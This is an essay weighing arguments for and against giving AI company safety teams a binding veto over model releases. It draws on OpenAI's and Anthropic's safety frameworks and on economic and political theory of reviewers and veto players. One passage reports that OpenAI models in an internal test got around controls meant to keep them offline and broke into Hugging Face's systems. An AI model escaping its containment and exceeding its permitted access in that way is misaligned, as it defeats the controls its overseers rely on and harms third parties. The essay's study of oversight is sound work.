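# Arguments against giving safety teams at AI companies a veto over releases

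## What a release veto is and who can stop a release at AI companies

Companies that build large AI models employ people to judge whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Such a safety team can be a research department, a committee of senior staff or a single officer. Its members test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They also check how well the safeguards hold up and report what they find. Usually somebody else decides whether to release the model.

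A release veto would give a safety team the right to stop the release of a model, and no executive at the company could overrule it. Supporters want it because the executives who decide today are also responsible for revenue and for the company's position against its rivals. Critics argue that a veto would block too much, give control to people who share one view of risk, and send users to less careful competitors. They would rather keep the safety team in an advisory role, where it has a right to be heard and makes recommendations but someone else decides. They would support that role with outside regulation, meaning legal duties, audits or approvals from a body the company does not control.

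The rules on who decides are mostly in safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in an early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fall short, and all three companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Someone still has to judge whether those conditions are met, and the argument over vetoes is about who that should be.

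### A veto and its weaker relatives

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Tuesday, and the Friday before, its safety team finds that users can persuade the model to help with biological weapons.

If the team has a right to be consulted, the executive in charge must hear the team's finding before deciding, but may still launch. The right still has some force if the team gives its advice in writing and others can read it, because the executive may later have to explain why the launch went ahead.

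A right to delay lets the safety team block a release for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The team might hold the launch for three weeks, or until the model passes a test it previously failed. When the hold has a fixed end, the company knows how long the delay will last. When the hold depends on a condition, it may in effect become a veto if the safety team both sets the standard and judges whether the model has met it.

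A safety team with a right of appeal can go to the board of directors when it loses an argument over a release. The directors do not run the product, but they can still decide against the team. Unless the launch is paused during the appeal, the model may already have users by the time the board decides.

A release veto differs from the other rights because no executive can override it, meaning decide to go ahead despite the safety team's objection. A team that can withhold its signature has no veto if the chief executive can sign in its place. The team still has a veto if only the board can override its refusal, because the definition used here concerns executives. How reassuring that is depends on how independent the directors are, and chief executives often sit on the board themselves.

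Vetoes also differ in whether a release needs the safety team's signature or goes ahead unless the team objects. If the team hasn't responded because it is short of staff or still running tests, the release is blocked in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

### Training, internal use and public release

A company can have a dangerous model on its own computers for months before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). External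 deployment is release in the ordinary sense.

A release veto covers only the last of these stages. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A release veto would not have applied, because the model mainly responsible, according to 日本時事新聞, was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

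OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate requirements for releasing a model and for developing one. It deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. A model that reaches the High level in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would suffice at the Critical level.

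OpenAI has since added gates at the earlier stages. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model at the Critical level, which it reached in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the precautions for Astra and similar models. This means employees do not get a model until it has been evaluated for alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI does not name who can approve a model for internal use.

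Staff appear to have more power to stop training than to stop a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for training runs and tests in which capable models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop when in doubt, although the pause applies only to that run or test, and nothing in the description bars an executive from restarting it.

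### Who decides at OpenAI

For releases, the default is the opposite. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a High or Critical threshold. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for further study, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm, or laboratory trials by outside evaluators.

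A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how severe harm could come about, which safeguards are meant to prevent it and how well they work. It also estimates the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants any further steps the group asks for to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

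Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, on decision-making, reserves "all final decisions" for the company's Leadership rather than the group, including whether to deploy and whether to accept residual risk. Leadership is defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates.

Appendix B sits awkwardly with the body of the framework. In the main text OpenAI commits itself to the rule that a model with High capability *must* have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it goes out, and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether they do. On those words alone, an adverse finding by the group would sink a release. But the chief executive can reject the group's recommendation and accept the risk that remains, which makes the chief executive the final judge of what "sufficiently" means. (OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if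 another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them.)

The appendix also prevents the group from blocking a release by delay. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The term comes from the United States Senate, where a minority can hold up a bill by refusing to let debate end. Here it means that an unfinished review or a missing recommendation does not hold up a launch. A company may want this rule because a committee with no power to refuse a release could otherwise block it by never finishing its work. But the clause is broader than that purpose requires, since it sets no minimum period for review and makes no exception for the most dangerous models. Read strictly, it does not even guarantee that the group will be consulted, because the chief executive may go ahead without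 it, although the group ordinarily reviews every release that falls under the framework.

The group has the final say on some smaller matters. It decides whether doubtful cases fall under the framework, and it approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether to make a safety incident public when staff disagree, as 日本時事新聞 reports, citing OpenAI's disclosure policy. These powers affect what the company examines and discloses, but they don't allow the group to stop a release.

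The chief executive also controls who sits in the group. OpenAI's Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint the members. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make, and OpenAI expects that post to rotate. OpenAI says it keeps terms short to bring in fresh perspectives, with enough reappointments to keep experience in the group. If the group had a veto, a member who blocked a profitable model could be dropped at the end of their term, without anyone having to overrule the decision. A veto meant to bind executives would need to come with some protection for the people who hold it.

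The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, would also have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Directors can therefore stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, but they depend on management and staff for most of what they know about a model. Appendix B does not give the Safety Advisory Group a right to appeal to the directors when it loses an argument, or require a launch to wait while they investigate. The board could also reverse a decision by the chief executive to hold a model back.

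The rules do give employees some visibility into release decisions. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees could therefore find a record of an override, and they can also report suspected violations of the framework. The public would see less, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but does not list the group's recommendation among the things it will publish.

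### The 2026 governance framework and the unfinished rewrite

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a lower bar than the first for the harms it covers, counting a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also contains a seemingly absolute rule that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down.

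For detail on how the rule governs deployment, OpenAI refers the reader back to Appendix B, under which the chief executive still decides. The only addition is in the EU, where the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models there, oversees systemic risk. When it announced the new policy, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

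Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's own statement that day was vaguer, saying that the company "will evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework and has kept using the old one. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the company judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release "under our Preparedness Framework", but did not say who made that judgement. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement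 learning (training by trial and reward). It added that it was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

The November document goes furthest, as it now requires a model to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the Safety Advisory Group *may* examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. This extends review to stages that a release veto would not cover. It is not clear that it changes who makes the final decision, and until OpenAI publishes a replacement for Appendix B, the 2025 text is the best evidence of who does.

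The rewrite also shows that a right set out in company policy depends on whoever can change the policy. Under the 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive then decides under the standard procedure. A release veto written into the framework would therefore last only as long as the chief executive, or a board willing to step in, wanted to keep it.

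Much the same is true of the team that would hold a veto. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. In a statement printed in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW also makes a reasonable case for spreading the work out, which is that warnings may be acted on sooner when risk analysts sit beside the engineers. But a veto needs an identifiable holder, and OpenAI's management can reorganize the team.

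### Anthropic's joint decision

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025. Under it, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of making sure the company carried out the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate and whether the company could go ahead with the model. If they decided to proceed, they first had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

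If both signatures were necessary, the officer could have stopped a release by refusing to sign, which is closer to a release veto than anything in OpenAI's rules. The officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so an executive held the power rather than a safety team independent of management. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and withdrawn its commitment to pause.

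| Company and decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or check the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: releasing a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board may reverse it |
| OpenAI: changing the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board may reverse it |
| Anthropic: releasing a model, under the May 2025 policy | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of it beforehand |

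## The case for a binding veto

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, already had the Safety Advisory Group make recommendations and the chief executive decide. Akash (2023), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new policy, proposed giving the chair of the advisory group and the head of the Preparedness team a veto over both development and deployment. Akash argued that if the chief executive thinks a model is safe but one of those two thinks it has an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, their disagreement is a good reason not to go ahead.

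In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have required the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board all to approve a risky release or training a model past a checkpoint. Each would also have had a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency until there was time to think. He objected that OpenAI's rules treated decisions to proceed and decisions to stop the same way. Supporters of a veto think stopping should be easier, because a mistaken delay loses some weeks of sales and use, while nobody can take back a release that has helped someone build a weapon.

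### Who gains from a launch and who pays

Executives gain a lot from a successful launch. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing for a share offering that could value it at about $1 trillion, and its annualised revenue of roughly $40 billion was below Anthropic's estimated $47 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. If a launch goes badly wrong, much of the harm falls on people with no connection to the company. They may sue, but they would have to trace the harm to the model, and a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

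Suppose a launch would earn a company $500 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the company's gain. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and a chief executive who looks only at the company's interests should launch.

That sum leaves out the benefit to users. If the model in the example were worth another $1 billion to them, the launch would be worthwhile, and an executive who thought only of profit would have made the right decision. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, where the possible harm to outsiders far exceeds what users could gain from having the model a few months sooner. It gives much less support to a veto over ordinary product faults.

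William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams trying to keep very capable AI systems under control. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, rather than someone who worked out the risk and ignored it for lack of liability. If he is right, heavier fines would help less than one might hope, because an executive who sincerely thinks the model is safe does not expect to pay them. Someone else has to look at the evidence and be able to disagree. Saunders's minimum condition for a high-risk decision is that it should not rest only with people who have vast amounts of money or power at stake.

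It is less clear that a safety team meets that condition. Its members often own shares too, and Saunders describes exit agreements under which OpenAI employees who criticised the company after leaving could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. (OpenAI has since taken steps to undo them.) He also doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about how it might go wrong. A safety team probably has less at stake in a launch than the chief executive does, but Saunders wants people from outside the company involved, and he does not propose a safety-team veto.

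### Advice against a deadline

By the week before a launch, the company has usually told customers and planned its publicity. An adviser who wants a delay must then persuade an executive to disappoint many people, often on the basis of incomplete test results, while the executive can go ahead without persuading the adviser. With a veto, the people who want to launch have to satisfy the safety team.

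Several people who held safety jobs at OpenAI have described this kind of pressure. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026).

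These accounts carry weight because both men saw the work from the inside, although an impression of haste is weaker evidence than a list of warnings that management overruled. Robinson's account also supports a veto only partly. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants, but he blames OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". A veto would not change that habit by itself, though it might give a cautious minority some protection from it.

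Advice sometimes works without a veto. Saunders recalls that the first draft of the 2023 framework did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the High or Critical level unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. But they were arguing about a policy when no finished model was awaiting release, and supporters of a veto worry about whether advice would work when one is.

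Mowshowitz's example of advice failing under pressure is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He writes that the engineers could advise against the launch but not block it, and that a veto would have prevented it. That is probably right if the engineers themselves had held the veto. Their employer, the contractor Morton Thiokol, at first recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged the recommendation in a telephone conference, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. If those managers had held the veto, they might well have given it up during the same call.

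### Problems fixed before anyone objects

A veto could also affect decisions made months before a launch. Suppose a product team finds in March that users can bypass a new model's safeguards with certain prompts. A proper fix would take two weeks. If the team leaves the weakness alone, the safety team has an even chance of finding it in June, when repairing and retesting the model would delay the launch by eight weeks.

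If the safety team can block the release, an unfixed weakness leads to an expected delay of four weeks, so the product team does better to spend two weeks fixing it in March. If the safety team can only advise, and executives override three objections out of four, the expected delay falls to one week, so the product team does better to leave the weakness in.

According to this argument, a safety team with a good veto seldom has to use it. This makes the benefit hard to measure. When a veto goes unused, outsiders can't easily tell whether the threat of it has made everyone work carefully or the safety team is afraid to use it.

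OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 offers a little support for a binding veto. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. Its rules required safeguards during development at that level, so a known stopping point may have led the company to do this work sooner. But OpenAI also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which alone would have been reason enough to hurry. No one on the safety side held a veto, so the case is better evidence for clear thresholds than for giving a particular person the right to enforce them.

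Deterrence also requires a product team to know in advance what will get a release blocked. Akash complained that the 2023 framework did not describe what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI might simply retrain a dangerous model until PhD students could no longer coax weapon designs out of it, or it might stop until researchers had fundamental new insights into how such models work. A product team that cannot tell which standard applies cannot prepare to meet it. If the standard is just a list of tests, the team has a reason to pass them whether or not the model becomes safer, and a veto strengthens that reason as well as the reason to fix the model. Mowshowitz warned about that kind of box-ticking in the same framework.

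### A promise outsiders can believe

Suppose a company promises in January that it will not release a model without adequate safeguards. In June a rival launches something better, and keeping the promise now looks expensive. Anyone could have foreseen in January that this might happen, so the promise reassures only those who already trusted the company. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A veto is meant to solve it by taking the decision away from the people who will be most tempted to break the promise.

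If the promise became believable, regulators could rely on it when deciding how closely to supervise the company. Rivals might also hold back more readily if they trusted others to do the same. A safety chief without a veto may give people false reassurance. *The Office With No Veto*, an article in the unsigned newsletter Roko's Basilisk, points out that appointing a safety chief comforts regulators, recruits and the public whether or not that person can block anything.

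A veto can have this effect only if outsiders can learn whether it works. In an article that Fortune (2025) published, Zico Kolter, who leads the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, would not say whether the committee had ever had to halt or alter a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore have no more reason to believe that it has stopped several dangerous launches than that it has stopped none. A safety team's veto would have the same weakness if its use were confidential.

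Executives must also be unable to abolish the veto when it becomes inconvenient, and company policy alone cannot guarantee this. One remedy is to give someone outside the company a say. Kolter's committee has some protection of this kind because OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, names him. Kolter says OpenAI's agreements largely confirm that the committee will keep the powers it already had. A similar agreement could protect a safety team's veto if the attorney general were willing to enforce it.

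A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how little some insiders trust a promise without such protection. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. A few weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for backing out of the commitment, and wrote that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing them for being outspoken. It says they mishandled sensitive information and that its safety commitment stands, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

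OpenAI may be right about the dismissals, but three people who had just worked there thought the promise about evaluators might not last. Their case is also relevant to who could safely hold a veto. Saunders had warned in 2024 that OpenAI could fire a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then pressure that person to stay silent.

### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

Supporters of a veto see OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose head Akash wanted to empower, as the best recent example of how easily management can rearrange an advisory function. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report, but the newspaper has not withdrawn it.

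Despite the denial, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, so they partly disagree about whether this still counts as a team. Calcalist reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as "deeper integration" of safety with research and model development. TNW's concern is that no single team now has a complete view.

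OpenAI had already broken up its seven-person mission alignment team that year and moved the staff elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February. That team's job was to promote the company's mission, so breaking it up is weaker evidence about release decisions. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

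None of this proves that OpenAI's models became less safe, and it is also a problem for the simplest form of the veto. Had OpenAI accepted Akash's proposal in 2023, the head of Preparedness would have held one of the two vetoes. Saunders writes that by 2024 the company had removed the person in that post from the team, in unclear circumstances. Two years later, the *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagreed about whether the team existed. Management could have given the veto to someone more accommodating or let it lapse, though it would have had more to explain than when it reassigned advisers.

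### What supporters concede

Proponents of a veto do not claim that its holder would always be right. Mowshowitz would leave reasonable decisions to the company's leadership, and accepts that not every disagreement with a release warrants a veto. He does not say who would enforce this distinction, and a nervous veto holder could treat every doubt as a potential catastrophe.

A reply to Akash's post pointed out that a company might also give the veto to someone who is unlikely to object. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, and would have more reason to pick agreeable ones if they could stop a launch.

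Supporters do not all see a veto as a substitute for law, either. Akash thinks voluntary commitments by individual companies will be insufficient and prefers rules that governments apply to every developer. Saunders backed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers disclose their risk assessments and would have protected whistleblowers. Critics who favour outside regulation therefore have some allies on the other side, and much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

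- How often would a veto block a release that was safe enough? Supporters expect few such cases, because product teams would fix problems early. Critics expect many, because a safety team takes the blame for a disaster and gets little credit for a good launch.
- Whose judgement would the veto express? It might be that of people with less to gain from the launch, or that of a small group who share one view of risk.
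- Would users and developers move to a competitor during a delay, and would that competitor be less careful?
- Would advice that executives may reject, or legal duties that they may not, stop the same dangerous releases without a veto?

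## The objection that a veto blocks too much

Critics of a release veto think it would block many models that were safe enough for every unsafe one it stopped. Supporters of a veto often cite *Challenger*, which NASA launched when it should have held back. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) studied NASA before and after the accident and counted both that kind of error and the opposite one, because an agency can also fail by refusing to launch things that would have flown safely.

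### Why a veto holder may lean toward blocking

Suppose a safety chief approves a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital chain. Investigators will find the chief's signature on the approval. If the chief instead blocks a model that would have helped doctors catch a rare cancer early, the patients never learn that they missed anything, and nobody investigates.

Suppose an unsafe release does ten times as much damage as a safe one does good. Blocking a model is then right once the chance that it is unsafe passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. But if the safety chief expects fifty times as much blame for a harmful release as for a needless block, the chief is better off blocking at 1 in 51, or about 2%. The chief would then block models with a risk between 2% and 9% to protect his or her career. Critics make a similar complaint about drug regulators, research ethics boards and the boards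 that approve software changes.

A safety team inside a company, by contrast, works alongside people who know what a blocked launch would have earned and will say so. Where the chief executive appoints the team, as at OpenAI, its members may worry more about annoying the chief executive than about public blame. So the pressure could lead a veto holder to block too much or too little. The company will still undercount the loss to users, because users don't complain about a product they have never seen.

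When a safety team has a veto, either the team or the executives can stop a release, so the more cautious side wins every time they disagree. A veto therefore does not average the views of a cautious safety team and executives who are too keen to launch.

### What a second screen adds

A veto would cause false alarms even if its holder were unbiased. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), assumes that everyone who judges projects sometimes gets them wrong. It compares two ways of arranging a pair of reviewers. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can accept it.

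If two reviewers each independently accept a given project with probability *p*, it passes a hierarchy, where both must accept it, with probability *p*², and a polyarchy, where either can accept it, with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The first probability is smaller unless *p* is 0 or 1. A hierarchy therefore rejects more bad projects and more good ones, however one defines good and bad.

A release veto turns a company with one decision-maker into a hierarchy, where both leadership and the safety team must approve a release. Suppose a company considers 1,000 releases, 950 sound and 50 unsound. Leadership approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, so without a veto 855 sound models and 15 unsound models reach users. If the safety team judges exactly as well as leadership and makes its mistakes independently, its veto blocks, on average, another 85.5 sound releases (10% of 855)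 and another 10.5 unsound ones (70% of 15).

Only about one veto in nine blocks an unsound model. The team is as careful as leadership, but leadership has already removed most of the unsound models, and fewer than 2% of those that remain are unsound. The veto is worthwhile only if an unsound release does more than about 8 times as much harm as a sound one does good (85.5 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 8.1). A third reviewer of the same quality would block another 77 sound releases and 3 unsound ones, which raises this threshold to about 24, and the threshold triples again with each further reviewer. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz later looked for the best number of reviewers and the best level of consensus, given both kinds of error and the cost of reviewing.

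In their 1985 paper, the choice between requiring one approval and requiring two depends only on projects with mixed reviews, because two approvals mean yes and two rejections mean no under either rule. If projects with mixed reviews are worth doing on average, one approval should be enough. A company should want a safety team veto if the models that its leadership likes and its safety team dislikes are, on average, not worth releasing.

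The objection is much weaker if the veto only delays the sound releases it blocks. Suppose the 85.5 sound models are released after further tests, having lost a tenth of their value. The delays then do as much harm as losing 8.55 sound releases, and the break-even figure falls from about 8 to about 0.8. The veto would be worthwhile even if an unsound release did slightly less harm than a sound one did good. This optimistically assumes that the extra tests clear every sound model and no unsound one. Delay may also take away more than a tenth of a model's value in a market where a rival can overtake it within months.

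### Shared evidence and catastrophic harm

The example also assumes that the two screens make independent mistakes, as Sah and Stiglitz do in their basic model. But at an AI company, leadership and the safety team may well read the same test report. If the team always agreed with leadership, its veto would block nothing. If it copied leadership half the time and judged independently the other half, it would block half as many releases of each kind as a fully independent team would, and the break-even figure would stay at 8.

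The veto works less well if the safety team shares leadership's blind spot. Suppose leadership approved the 15 unsound models because they behaved well in the company's tests. The safety team sees the same results and passes 80% of these models rather than 30%, while still rejecting a tenth of the sound ones for other reasons. The veto then blocks as many sound releases as before but stops far fewer unsound ones. If the team instead runs better tests of its own, it might pass 98% of the sound models and only 10% of the unsound ones that leadership approved.

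| What the safety team adds | Extra sound releases blocked | Extra unsound releases blocked | Veto pays if an unsound release costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent screen of equal quality | 85.5 | 10.5 | 8.1 times a sound one's value |
| The same screen, with sound releases only delayed | 85.5 (a tenth of their value lost) | 10.5 | 0.8 times |
| A screen with leadership's blind spot | 85.5 | 3 | 28.5 times |
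| A screen with better tests of its own | 17.1 | 13.5 | 1.3 times |
| An equal screen, when only 5 candidates in 1,000 are unsound | 89.6 | 1.05 | 85 times |

None of these figures includes sound releases delayed only because the team has not finished its review. OpenAI's "filibuster" clause is meant to prevent such delays.

The last row shows a problem with judging a veto by its record. If a veto deters careless work, as supporters expect, fewer unsound models reach the safety team and a larger share of its remaining vetoes will be false alarms, so stronger deterrence would make the veto look worse.

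Catastrophic harm affects the calculation more than anything else. Suppose a sound release is worth $1 billion and an unsound one costs $100 billion on average. The veto in the first row then gives up $85.5 billion of benefits and prevents more than $1 trillion of damage. But an unsound release is one without adequate safeguards, and most such releases might do no great harm. If 1 in 20 led to a $100 billion disaster, the average cost would be $5 billion, and a veto that blocked sound models permanently would lose more than it saved. It would break even at about 1 in 12, or at about 1 in 120 if it only delayed sound models. For a disaster that could kill much of humanity, a tiny probability is enough to justify the veto, so the answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

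### How reviewers behave in practice

People also change their standards when they know that someone else will check their work. Sah and Stiglitz show that a reviewer in a hierarchy can be more lenient, because a bad project still has to get past the other reviewer. In the example, leadership might begin to pass 95% of sound models and 50% of unsound ones and leave the hard cases to the safety team. The company would then lose about 43 more sound releases and stop 7.5 more unsound ones than if leadership had acted alone under its old standards. That is half as many sound releases blocked as before, but also less protection than the veto seemed to offer. Once Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers adjust their standards, they could no longer be sure that a hierarchy rejects more good projects or more bad ones.

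The first large test of the theory came a quarter of a century after it was proposed, perhaps because missed opportunities are hard to observe. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested it on mutual funds, where later share prices show which stocks a fund was wrong to buy and which it was wrong to pass over. The study covered 153,457 purchases by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Funds whose managers all had to agree bought fewer stocks than funds where any one manager could buy. They also missed more good stocks and bought fewer bad ones, as the theory predicts.

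Adopting a release veto would be a smaller change, from one decision-maker to two who must agree. The closest comparison in Csaszar's data is between funds with a single manager and funds that required consensus. The differences were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant, so the best evidence for the theory is weakest for the kind of change a veto would make. Share prices are also noisy, so a small effect could easily go undetected.

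### When the people who must agree want different things

Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers share a goal and disagree only when one of them makes a mistake, but a safety team and a chief executive may disagree because one will accept more risk than the other. The political scientist George Tsebelis studies such disagreements between governments, parties and parliaments. His *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) defines a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before the status quo can change. Each player prefers some changes to the status quo, and only a change that all of them prefer can go through. Adding a veto player can therefore reduce the set of changes that can go through but cannot enlarge it.

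One of his examples is the European Community before 1987, when its member governments in practice decided by unanimity. The Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting, which took away each government's veto over many laws. The Community then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

Some vetoes make no difference. Suppose a chief executive would launch a model with up to a 5% chance of serious harm, and a board with its own veto would accept only 1%. A safety team that would accept 2% adds nothing, provided everyone agrees on the estimates, because the board already refuses every model the team would refuse. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". At OpenAI, the board can reverse a launch but does not have to approve it. A safety team with a 2% limit would therefore block every model with a risk between 2% and 5%, unless the board already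 stopped them.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, tested whether wider disagreement between coalition parties reduces the number of reforms, using data on about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries. Across all governments, they found no sign that it did. But in coalitions with just enough seats for a majority, where every party's consent was necessary, going from very little disagreement to a great deal cut reforms by about 32%. By analogy, a safety team's formal veto may matter little if management can get round it. Otherwise, the number of blocked releases should depend heavily on how much the team and management disagree.

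For Tsebelis, whether stability is good or bad depends on whether one likes the status quo. For an AI company, the status quo is the model it already sells. If a new model is harder to misuse than the old one but still falls short of the safety team's standard, a veto leaves users with the more dangerous model.

### Proof that nobody can supply

This arithmetic assumes that a reviewer can usually tell a sound model from an unsound one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its tests could not settle the matter. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick, easy tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive wet-lab trial (a study with real laboratory work), and those results were still ambiguous.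 Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Given the same evidence, a veto holder would have blocked all of these models if they required proof of safety, but none if they required proof of danger.

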